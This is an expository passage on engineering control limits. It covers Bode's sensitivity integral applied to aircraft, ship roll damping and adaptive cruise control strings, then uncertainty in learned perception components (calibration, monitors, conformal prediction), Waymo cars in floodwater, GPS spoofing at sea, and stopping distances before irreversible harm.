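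Suppose an engineer wants |S| = 0.1 at every frequency up to 1 rad/s. That band contributes ln 0.1 = −2.3 to the integral, so higher frequencies must contribute +2.3. Spreading this contribution over a wider range reduces the amplification at each frequency, but Stein points out that the loop must then behave exactly as designed at very high frequencies, where structures bend and computers sample too slowly. He calls the range in which the hardware follows the design the available bandwidth. It is always finite, so the amplification can't be made arbitrarily small. The table shows how the amplification depends on the available bandwidth, assuming an even spread.

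| Open loop | Frequencies left for amplification | Total they must contribute | Amplification there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1 to 5 rad/s | 2.3 | about 1.8 times |
| Stable | 1 to 2 rad/s | 2.3 | 10 times |
| One unstable pole at 1 rad/s | 1 to 5 rad/s | 2.3 + π = 5.4 | about 3.9 times |

Raising the gain reduces slow deviations further but amplifies some faster ones more. In the simple loop L = k/(s(s + 1)), where s = iω, raising k from 1 to 4 cuts the deviation remaining at 0.1 rad/s from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent of its size without feedback. The worst amplification, which occurs at a higher frequency, rises from a factor of about 1.5 to about 2.3.

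The integral fixes the average of ln|S| but not the total error. Suppose a vehicle with the design in the table's first row meets swings of 10 units below 1 rad/s and only 0.5 units between 1 and 5 rad/s. Feedback cuts the large swings to 1 unit and raises the small ones to about 0.9. But if the 10-unit swings come in the upper band, the same controller raises them to about 18 units. Feedback reduces total error when the designer can put the amplification at frequencies where there is little disturbance, so a design tuned to expected conditions depends on those conditions occurring.

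### Aircraft that need feedback to fly

The designers of the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, made it unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift, which reduces efficiency and adds weight. At some speeds its unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, so a small uncorrected pitching motion would double in about an eighth of a second. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which no pilot could keep up for long.

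Bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. The designers wanted good suppression up to 3 rad/s. If the amplification is level from there to 40 rad/s, Bode's integral puts its smallest possible value at

e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

Stein gives a value of about 1.75. Without the unstable pole, the same formula gives e^(3/40), or about 1.08, so nearly all of the penalty came from the instability. American military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's best loop reached 35 degrees. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate before it oscillates. Several teams had used advanced design software, but none found a controller that met the rules. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without an accident.

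The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was about half as unstable as the X-29. In February 1989, a Gripen crashed on landing during one of the first test flights. Its flight computers, which were conventional automation, had apparently worked as designed. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 production aircraft by 1996.

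Stein links the Gripen to Bode's integral through the rate limit, the greatest speed at which an actuator can move a control surface. If the limit is 50 degrees a second, the surface can follow 5-degree swings up to 10 rad/s, but 25-degree swings only up to 2 rad/s. A large, fast command therefore reduces the available bandwidth just when the aircraft needs it. In the X-29 calculation, halving the bandwidth to 20 rad/s would raise the smallest amplification from 1.7 to about 3.

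Stein rightly calls this reasoning heuristic, because a loop that hits its rate limit is no longer linear and Bode's theorem no longer strictly applies. The X-29 illustrates the theorem better. The Gripen shows what can happen when a design with little margin leaves the conditions in which the linear calculation was valid. It also shows that the trade-off need not make an aircraft unusable, since the third version of the control laws made the same unstable aircraft fit for service.

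### Ships that roll less in one sea and more in another

A ship's rudder heels the ship as well as turning it, so an autopilot can use the rudder to reduce rolling caused by waves. This is much cheaper than fitting stabiliser fins. *Rudder Roll Stabilization for Ships* (van Amerongen, van der Klugt and van Nauta Lemke, 1990) reports that an autopilot using optimisation and adaptive control, rather than a neural network, performed robustly in simulations and full-scale trials. According to Blanke and Christensen (1993), trials on several vessels showed roll reductions of 50 to 70 per cent.

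But when the rudder goes over, the ship leans first one way and then, as it begins to turn, the other way. This nonminimum-phase behaviour makes the trade-off stricter than Bode's. A related formula, the Poisson integral, gives each frequency a weight, and for a stable ship the weighted average of ln|S| is zero. Because the weights have a fixed total, a controller can no longer make the amplification negligible by spreading it over an unlimited range of frequencies. If a controller cuts roll by 60 per cent over frequencies that carry a third of the weight, it must amplify roll by at least 1.6 times on average over the rest. If those frequencies carry half of the weight, the minimum is 2.5 times. *Quantitative analysis and design of a rudder roll damping control* (1998) shows that a designer can use the formula to estimate the trade-off before designing any controller.

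Which side of the trade a ship gets depends on its course. A ship moving at speed U meets waves of frequency ω at the frequency

ω − (ω²U/g) cos χ

where g is the acceleration of gravity and χ is the angle between the ship's heading and the direction in which the waves travel. Take a swell with a period of about 13 seconds and a ship moving at 8 metres a second, or 16 knots. With the swell coming from 45 degrees off the stern, the ship meets a wave about every 18 seconds. If the captain turns so that the swell comes from 45 degrees off the bow, the interval falls to about 10 seconds. The sea is the same, but the rolling may have moved from the frequencies that the controller suppresses to those that it amplifies. *Rudder Roll Stabilisation of Ships* warns that this can happen if the controller does not adapt to changes in the waves.

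An adaptive controller has an advantage because most of the wave energy at any one time lies in a fairly narrow frequency band. The controller can estimate that band, suppress roll there and move the amplification to other frequencies. It still needs a good model of the ship. Blanke and Christensen describe a series of sister ships in which the system worked very well on the first ship and much less well on later ones. Yang and Blanke (1998), in *Rudder-Roll Damping Controller Design using Mu Synthesis*, describe sister ships with the same hull shape that differed only slightly in their bilge keels, rudder shape and loading. They designed a controller that tolerated such differences in simulation.

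Shipbuilders can also change the ship instead of the controller. *Assessing Linear Control Strategies for Zero-Speed Fin Roll Damping* (2025) cites the limits set by nonminimum-phase behaviour as one reason owners generally prefer dedicated stabilisers to the rudder. Fins cost more, but they give the designer a better trade-off to start from.

### Strings of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar or another sensor to keep a car at a set gap behind the car ahead. Even when each car follows the one ahead well, a small change of speed can grow as it passes down a line of cars. Engineers call the line string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if they grow.

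Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. The manufacturers keep their code secret, so the researchers fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car travels in h seconds at its current speed. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

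They then put seven identical cars, on the shortest setting, behind a lead car travelling at 50 miles an hour. When the lead car slowed to 44, each follower braked harder than the one before it. The drop in speed grew from 6 miles an hour to 25, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The last car, where the drop was greatest, fell below 25 miles an hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge.

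The fitted numbers show how far the cars were from stability. If one ignores delays, the general criterion in Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux's *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reduces for this model to

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

For the fourteen settings that Gunter and colleagues measured, the left-hand side is between 0.3 and 0.9. A longer time gap h raises it, and the disturbance grew more slowly in most of their simulations at the longest setting. Stronger reactions to speed differences also raise it but make the ride less smooth. Korbmacher and colleagues blame manufacturers' preference for comfort, which gives each driver a gentle ride but passes a larger disturbance to the cars further back.

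Delay makes the problem harder, and here a close relative of Bode's integral applies. Let G be the ratio of the follower's speed swing to the leader's. For any linear controller that responds only to the car ahead and holds a steady time gap,

∫₀^∞ (ln|G|/ω²) dω ≥ −(π/2) × (time gap − delay)

A string-stable controller must keep |G| at or below 1 at every frequency, which makes the left-hand side negative. This is possible only if the time gap is longer than the delay. On its shortest setting, the car in the eight-vehicle test had a fitted time gap of 0.82 seconds and a fitted delay of 0.95 seconds. If those estimates are right, no choice of k₁ and k₂ would have made the string stable. On the longest setting, the time gap was 2.05 seconds and the delay was 0.99 seconds, so better tuning could have made it stable.

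When vehicles keep a constant distance, the time gap is zero, so amplification is unavoidable. Engineers have known this since the 1990s, and some accept it to keep gaps short. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) simulates a string of 30 vehicles to find how far back in the string the amplification reaches a physical or safety limit.

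Other road tests had similar results to the American one. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 test in which seven cars with ACC drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and strings of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions. Tests of ten cars in Hungary in 2021 also found instability. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still describes commercial systems as "not necessarily string stable".

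Human drivers amplify disturbances too. In a Japanese experiment from 2008, 22 people driving round a circular track at a steady speed soon produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. When researchers repeated the experiment in 2018 and switched on automated control with a long gap in one car, the waves largely died away. It is unsettled whether ordinary ACC is better or worse than a human driver. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it is often worse, while Gunter and colleagues thought it might still be better but did not compare the two. Even an unstable system can help a little. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that strings of moderate length with one such system still damped some disturbances.

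### New information changes the trade

Bode's theorem assumes that the controller learns of a disturbance only through the deviation it causes. A controller with advance warning or other side information about the disturbance can act without waiting for a deviation. If a forecast allowed a ship to cancel 80 per cent of each wave's effect at every frequency, the deviation would fall to a fifth of its original size at every frequency, rather than falling at some and rising at others.

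In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (2007), Nuno Martins, Munther Dahleh and John Doyle worked out how much a controller can gain from a preview of the disturbance sent over a channel of limited capacity. Under their assumptions, the limit differs from Bode's only by a constant, which depends on how much information the channel carries per unit of time. A channel with more capacity allows a larger reduction in the average of ln|S|, though a controller that uses the preview poorly may not reach the limit.

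In cooperative adaptive cruise control, a car transmits its speed, acceleration and sometimes its intentions by radio to the cars behind, so a follower can begin to brake before its radar detects a change in the gap. Korbmacher and colleagues report a 2010 test in which this cut time gaps to 0.6 seconds, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. In a 2014 comparison, four cars were string stable with cooperative but not with ordinary adaptive cruise control. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a four-vehicle string in which each vehicle uses data from up to two vehicles ahead. The settings met the criteria for string stability in simulation, and the researchers then ran the same manoeuvre with real vehicles.

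The radio link allows both a shorter gap and a steadier string, which retuning the same radar could achieve only up to a point. The link is not enough for every design, since the 30-vehicle string with constant distances also used cooperative control. It also depends on other people's cars having the equipment, which Korbmacher and colleagues doubt will be common soon.

To judge an intelligent control system, it is therefore useful to know what information it receives that the old controller lacked. With the same sensors and delay, better tuning can move the amplification to frequencies where it does less harm, but reducing error at some frequencies still increases it at others. If the system also receives a wave forecast or data from the cars ahead, the total error can fall much further.

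### Nonlinear and learned controllers

A neural network is not linear, so Bode's integral does not apply to it directly. There may not be a sensitivity function, because the controller can respond differently to large and small disturbances. Engineers can make use of this difference. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that limits how strongly a car reacts to large errors in its gap. In its simulations, a group of five different vehicles was string stable. The guarantees depend on a mathematical model of the vehicles, and the tests were simulations, some using recorded traffic.

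Nonlinear controllers also face limits. In 2003 Guojun Zang and Pablo Iglesias used information theory to extend Bode's integral to nonlinear systems. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that limits of this information-theoretic kind hold for any causal controller (one that uses only present and past data) that stabilises the system, explicitly including controllers based on learning. A network that replaces an old autopilot and receives the same measurements is still subject to such a limit, however long its developers train it.

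These limits are less informative than Bode's because they restrict an average over random disturbances. They don't show which waves or braking patterns a particular network will amplify, or by how much. An engineer can find a linear autopilot's weak frequencies by plotting |S|, but has to run tests to search for the disturbances that a network amplifies.

Stein describes another limit. A rudder or an elevator can move only so far and so fast, so if a vehicle is unstable, some deviations are too large for any controller to correct. Learning may help a controller use the full range the hardware allows, but it cannot extend that range.

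Some evidence from the road suggests that learned controllers can damp stop-and-go waves. In 2023, researchers on the American CIRCLES project used 100 specially equipped cars in highway traffic to test a cruise controller they had trained by reinforcement learning. Korbmacher and colleagues report that it improved traffic flow and reduced the waves. A hand-written controller with a long enough gap had already damped waves on the circular track, so this result doesn't show that learning overcame a limit.

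A learned component may be more useful as a source of information than as a replacement for the control law. For example, a camera-based neural network that recognises brake lights three cars ahead can give the controller a warning that its radar cannot. But a false detection would make the car brake unnecessarily and send a new disturbance to the cars behind.

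## The uncertainty that learned components bring

A neural network that recognises brake lights in camera images can also make errors that nobody can list in advance. As with pedestrians, there is no written definition of a brake light to check the network against. Such a definition would have to describe, in millions of pixel values, how every lamp looks at every distance and in every kind of weather.

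### Examples in place of a specification

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and a network can learn from examples instead. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify.

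Developers therefore test a network on labelled images that it did not train on, and count its mistakes. The proportion it gets wrong is a fair estimate of its error rate in use only if the images in use resemble the test images.

Training examples may not match the conditions that engineers have written down. Dario and colleagues studied networks that find the runway in a picture taken during landing, so that a computer can work out the aircraft's position. The public image collection they used, LARD, has 12,212 synthetic training images. The operational design domain, which sets out the conditions the system is designed for, included limits on the aircraft's position and angles, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach. Of the images, 7,868 (64 per cent) fell within those limits, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

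Distribution shift has two main forms. In a covariate shift, familiar objects look different because of fog, low sun or a dirty lens. In a semantic shift, the content is new, such as a type of vehicle that is not in the training images. Either form can occur after a system has passed its tests, since traffic and streets change over the years.

### Confidence and calibration

Suppose a network sorts objects into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into percentages:

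confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all classes)

Scores of 6, 1 and 0 give 99.1 per cent for "car", but the formula only compares the three classes with one another. If the camera picks up a fallen tree, the percentages still add up to 100. If the tree happens to produce the same scores, the output is again "car" with 99.1 per cent confidence. An unfamiliar image can even produce scores that are further apart, such as 12, 2 and 0, which give 99.995 per cent. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the confidence scores of object detectors often overstate or understate the true uncertainty.

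A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of all the objects it labels with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent should have the right label:

P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

Calibration always depends on the mix of inputs. For example, a classifier might be right 99 per cent of the time on familiar inputs and 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones, which make up 1 per cent of the total.

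| Per 10,000 inputs | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 1% | 99 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.39% | 139 |

The unfamiliar 1 per cent of inputs causes about 29 per cent of the errors. If the classifier attached a confidence of 98.61 per cent to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on this mix but far too confident on the unfamiliar inputs. If a storm raised the share of unfamiliar inputs to 10 per cent, errors would rise from 139 to 490 with no change to the software. A developer who tested only familiar inputs would report an error rate of 1 per cent in both cases.

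### What testing can find

A neural network could label a tree as a car without malfunctioning, so the error would fall under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for "safety of the intended functionality". The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Low sun that hides a traffic light from the camera |
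| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody tested, but for which the car stops | A figure painted on a van, before the first car brakes for it |

Testing can move a scenario from unknown to known, but developers can make it safe only by redesigning the system or by narrowing the operational design domain so that the vehicle no longer meets the scenario. A redesign can also make a safe scenario hazardous without anyone noticing, as Waymo's August 2025 software release apparently did with stopped school buses.

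How much testing achieves depends on whether the risk comes from many rare hazards or a few common ones. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown hazards, and a car meets each one independently about once in 100 million miles. It then meets one of them about once in 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles of test driving, each hazard has about a 37 per cent chance of not having appeared, so roughly 370 remain unknown. Even if engineers fixed all the others perfectly, a car would still meet an unknown hazard about once in 270,000 miles. If the same total risk came from a single hazard, testers would almost certainly have found it within the first million miles.

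Testing will miss some hazards, so engineers also try to make the system detect, while it is running, when an output may be wrong.

### Ensembles

In an ensemble, developers train several networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data. Each network processes every new image, and the spread of their outputs serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The outputs can differ more on unfamiliar images, because training has pushed the networks towards the same output only on familiar ones.

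If five networks with the accuracies in the example above answer a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 32 per cent of unfamiliar images, not much better than the 40 per cent for a single network. But all five agree on only 9 per cent of these images, so disagreement gives a warning on the other 91 per cent. The ensemble is therefore more useful for detecting unfamiliar images than for classifying them by majority vote, although the networks also disagree on about 5 per cent of familiar images, which would cause false alarms.

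The networks in an ensemble may not make independent errors. Networks that learned from the same images have the same gaps, and if none of the images showed a flooded road, all of them might label the water as dry asphalt. However, Zouzou and colleagues tested two runway detectors of different designs, tuned on the same data, and found that how closely one located a runway did not predict how closely the other did. Both detectors were highly accurate, so this result mostly concerns small errors in placing a box around the runway and is weak evidence about rare, gross errors. The researchers' own objection to ensembles is that running several networks takes more computation, which matters in a system that has to respond in real time.

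### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can reject an input before the network processes it, or reject the network's output before the controller uses it. Dario and colleagues built three monitors for their runway detector and placed them in series:

1. An operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles, which would come from other sensors, with the stated limits.
2. An image monitor calculates the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied it is) and number of edges. It rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than nearly all of the training images.
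3. An output monitor looks at values in the network's last layer before the output. It rejects a detection whose values lie outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

The operating-conditions monitor can check only the conditions recorded in its data. The stated conditions for the runway detector included clear daylight and no fog, but the image collection had no weather records, so the monitor could check only position and angles. To test the effect of this gap, the researchers took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on and added fog, noise, two kinds of blur or excess brightness at three strengths. The recorded position stays the same in every altered copy, so the operating-conditions monitor cannot detect these changes, and the image and output monitors must do so instead.

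The image monitor treats unfamiliar images as the ones the network will get wrong. Dario and colleagues call this "at best, a rough proxy", because networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Brightness and similar properties can also stay normal when a new kind of object appears. Output monitors instead look for signs of the error itself. Some check whether an object's label keeps changing, as it did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

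Monitors also reject good inputs. If each of the four image properties led to the rejection of 1 per cent of familiar images, independently of the others, the monitor would reject 3.9 per cent of them. If it also caught 90 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, the errors reaching the controller in the example with 10,000 inputs would fall from 139 to 99, but the monitor would reject about 480 inputs, 390 of them familiar. That may be a good trade-off on an approach in clear weather, where the pilots can look out of the window or climb away and try again. It is a worse one for a car that has to brake on a motorway at each rejection. Dario and colleagues therefore score a monitor on the dangerous images it catches and misses, and on the safe images it rejects.

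*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation. A receiver can compare signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate a position, and reject the result if they are inconsistent. In the landing system, a network locates several points on the runway image and estimates an uncertainty for each, and the software uses a similar test to reject faulty outputs. On a dataset of runway images, the researchers report well-calibrated uncertainties with sub-pixel precision. The check relies on wrong points being inconsistent with one another. If the network located all the points on a parallel strip of tarmac, they might be consistent enough to pass.

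### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range, and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. In a simple version for a runway detector, the engineer chooses a permitted error rate α and then:

1. takes n labelled images on which the network did not train;
2. measures, for each image, how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to enclose the true runway;
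3. sorts these n numbers and picks the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up;
4. enlarges every future box by that many pixels.

With 99 images and α = 10 per cent, the engineer picks the 90th smallest number. The coverage guarantee is

P(the enlarged box contains the runway) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 calibration images and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new image's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even if the network is poor, though its boxes will be larger.

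Distribution shift breaks the assumption. If the calibration images show clear weather and the new image shows fog, the new number will probably fall near the top of the list, because the network locates the runway less well. Its chance of falling among the first 90 might then be 50 per cent or 5 per cent, and the method does not reveal the change. The guarantee also holds only on average, so 90 per cent coverage could mean 90.9 per cent on the 99 per cent of images that are familiar and zero on the rest.

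Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to two detectors from the YOLO family, which they had tuned on 11,546 synthetic images. The test set had 2,315 images, some of them real. The detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on the usual measure, which is based on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. But the next stage of the landing system has to find the runway's corners, so the box must enclose the whole runway. When the researchers added that requirement, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. They then enlarged the boxes with a coverage target of 70 per cent, which added an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Coverage came out between 73.9 and 77.1 per cent, and the stricter scores rose to between 53 and 57.

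The guarantee held on this data, but about a quarter of the boxes cut off part of the runway, and certification of a landing aid would surely require far better. A stricter target needs more images, because the position in step 3 can't be higher than n. Zouzou and colleagues divide the permitted error among the four sides of the box, which raises the minimum to 4/α − 1 images. For 99.9 per cent coverage that is 3,999 images, more than their whole test set. For an error rate of one in a million it is about four million, and all of them must be exchangeable with future landings. Many pictures of a few runways would not be enough, because pictures of the same runway are very similar. Dario and colleagues split their data by runway for the same reason.

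### Waymo's cars and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it continued at reduced speed. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank, so it is not public whether a learned component was at fault.

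The car had detected the possible danger, so this was not simply a confident wrong answer. An estimate of danger helps only if the decision rule gives it enough weight. Suppose that entering impassable water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable is above about 0.1 per cent. If the rule stopped the car only above 50 per cent, the car would drive into the creek even with a perfectly calibrated estimate of 5 per cent.

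The hazard was already known. Government Technology reports that Waymo cars with passengers had previously got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September.

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was quick and didn't require better detection of water, but it relied on predicting the flood. In May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory. A videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times on one journey (AJC, 2026). She said the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed and, under a bridge, took the lane with more water although cars in the other lane were getting through. Waymo said that official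 alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

On November 18, 2.31 inches of rain fell on central San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance, but the mayor counted at least five of its cars stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that blocked junctions, apparently because they could not drive through the water. Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A stationary car is much safer for its passengers than one in a creek, but it can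 hold up an ambulance. Suspending the service avoids both problems but leaves people without it.

### False positions at sea

Instruments without neural networks can also give wrong readings with high stated confidence. Ships take their positions from satellite signals that are very weak by the time they arrive, so a transmitter on shore can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually loses its position and sounds an alarm, but a spoofed receiver may keep displaying a position that is miles from the ship, with a small stated error.

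On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and analysts at Windward, a maritime data company, attributed the grounding to interference with satellite navigation. In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman during heavy interference in the region. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement, so interference may have played little part. After the war with Iran began at the end of February 2026, Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference in the region within a day. Nothing published about these cases suggests that a learned component was involved.

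Any navigation software that combines several sources is vulnerable, because it normally gives more weight to the source with the smaller stated error. Suppose the position worked out from speed and compass has a standard error of 300 metres, and the receiver states an error of 5 metres. The standard formula gives the satellite position a weight of

300² / (300² + 5²) ≈ 0.9997

If the satellite position is 1,000 metres wrong, the combined position is wrong by the same amount, to within a metre. The receiver's reported error is badly calibrated in the same sense as a classifier's confidence in fog. The ship will be in the wrong place whether a standard autopilot or a neural network steers it.

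Software can reject sudden jumps in a satellite position, since a move of five nautical miles in a minute implies a speed of 300 knots. But if someone transmitting false signals shifts the position by only 20 metres a minute, the ship appears to drift at about 0.65 knots, which a navigator could mistake for an ordinary current. After an hour the ship is 1.2 kilometres from where the chart display shows it. Comparing the satellite signals with one another doesn't help if the transmitter imitates all of them consistently. The crew needs a source that doesn't depend on satellites, such as the radar distance to a headland or the depth under the keel. A neural network that recognises lighthouses in camera images could be another, and in that role a learned component would reduce uncertainty.

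### What wide sensing and constant attention remove

Human drivers and watchkeepers also bring a great deal of uncertainty. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels 54 metres without looking at the road, and misses information that was available. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect that information in all directions at once, and radar and lidar work in the dark. These sensors don't get tired, as a ship's lookout may at four in the morning after seeing nothing for hours. People also misjudge floodwater, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into floodwater.

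The benefit can't easily be had without the drawback, because a learned component usually has to turn the camera images into a list of cars and cyclists. So the useful comparison is between the two packages. Suppose that a human driver makes an error on 2 per cent of inputs, familiar or not, mostly through inattention. The classifier from the earlier example errs on 1.39 per cent, so it is better overall, although its error rate on unfamiliar inputs is 20 times the driver's. The two are equal when

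0.01 × (1 − u) + 0.40 × u = 0.02

where u is the share of unfamiliar inputs. The solution is u ≈ 2.6 per cent. Below that share the classifier makes fewer errors, and above it the driver does, so the same software could be safer than a person in Phoenix in May and less safe in a San Francisco storm.

Results from the road suggest that u is usually low enough where Waymo operates. Waymo (2026) claims that its system cuts injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93 per cent, those involving cyclists by 86 per cent and those involving motorcyclists by 82 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of attention from that of cautious driving or a careful choice of routes. Waymo also decides when its cars stay off the road. When it parked its San Francisco cars because of flooding, they added no miles or crashes to its record, while human drivers who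 went out in the same storms faced the full risk.

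## Irreversible consequences and the last moment to act

When Waymo took its cars off the road before a storm, it made that decision hours before any of them could have reached deep water. A car already driving towards the water has at most a few seconds in which braking or steering can still keep it out.

### Commitment comes before harm

An irreversible harm, such as a death or a sunk ship, is one that nobody can undo. An irreversible commitment comes earlier, at the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. When a car travelling at 50 km/h is 5 metres from a wall, everyone in it is still unhurt, but the driver can no longer stop in time.

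To say where that point lies, engineers describe a vehicle by its state, which includes its position, speed and direction. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) starts from a failure set F, the states that a system should never enter, and defines the viability kernel V as the states from which it can avoid F for all time:

V = {x : at least one sequence of actions starting from x keeps the system out of F for ever}

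States in V are recoverable. A controller that only checks at each step that it is not yet in F can still fail, because some states lie outside both sets, where failure has not happened yet but is unavoidable. When the failure is a collision, roboticists call these inevitable collision states, which Fraichard and Asama (2004) defined in *Inevitable collision states* as states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the vehicle does.

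A car heading straight for a wall, with no room to steer, is in such a state when

distance to the wall < v²/(2a)

where v is its speed and a is its hardest possible braking. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, points out that at low speeds the region is hardly larger than the obstacle, but that it grows with the square of speed. His most vivid example is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of passages. It may be doomed from the entrance, however far away the nearest wall is, because it can't stop. A car in a dead-end alley is trapped too, but it can stand still and avoid a collision.

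In traffic, nobody can calculate exactly which states still allow a vehicle to avoid a collision. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either rule out too many safe states or give no proper guarantee. The calculation is easier after a crash, when recordings show the paths of all the other vehicles. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses such recordings to search for any path that would have avoided the crash without exceeding the tyres' grip. The collision became unavoidable when the last such path disappeared. A controller on the road has to predict the other vehicles' paths, so it can be wrong about how much time it has left to avoid a collision.

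### How long each vehicle has

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = v × reaction time + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) and braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are applied. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 21 metres first, and so needs 35 metres in all. A controller that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs a total of 21 metres. If a child steps out 25 metres ahead, the controller stops the car with 4 metres to spare, while the driver hits the child at about 42 km/h.

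| Vehicle | Distance to stop | Other way out |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, reaction 1.5 s | 35 m | Steer, if there is room |
| Car at 50 km/h, reaction 0.5 s | 21 m | Steer, if there is room |
| 300 m ship at full speed | Up to 4.5 km | Turn, if there is room |
| Airliner past its decision speed | May exceed the runway left | Take off, then land |

Quick reactions can't make up for much extra speed. At 100 km/h, even the controller needs 69 metres to stop, twice as far as the slower-reacting driver needs at 50 km/h.

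The ship's figure comes from the IMO's manoeuvring standards, which allow a ship up to 15 of its own lengths to stop from full speed with the engine full astern, and more for some very large ships. For a 300 m ship, that is 4.5 km, and slowing steadily from 16 knots over that distance takes about 18 minutes. In open water the officer would turn instead. The same standards require a ship to turn through 90 degrees before it has moved more than 4.5 lengths along its original course, which is 1.35 km here. In a narrow channel there may be no room to turn, and the last moment to act then comes much earlier.

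Reacting a second sooner saves this ship 8 metres out of 4,500, which makes almost no difference. To be useful, an intelligent control system at sea has to detect danger several minutes earlier or monitor without lapses.

Before takeoff, an aircraft's crew calculate a decision speed, V₁, from the weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V₁, they can stop on the runway. Above it they can't count on stopping, but the aircraft is still in a recoverable state if they continue the takeoff, because they have already checked that it can climb on the remaining engines. They calculate V₁ beforehand because an airliner at 140 knots covers 72 metres every second, and few people would weigh up the choice well at that speed.

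### What it is worth to wait

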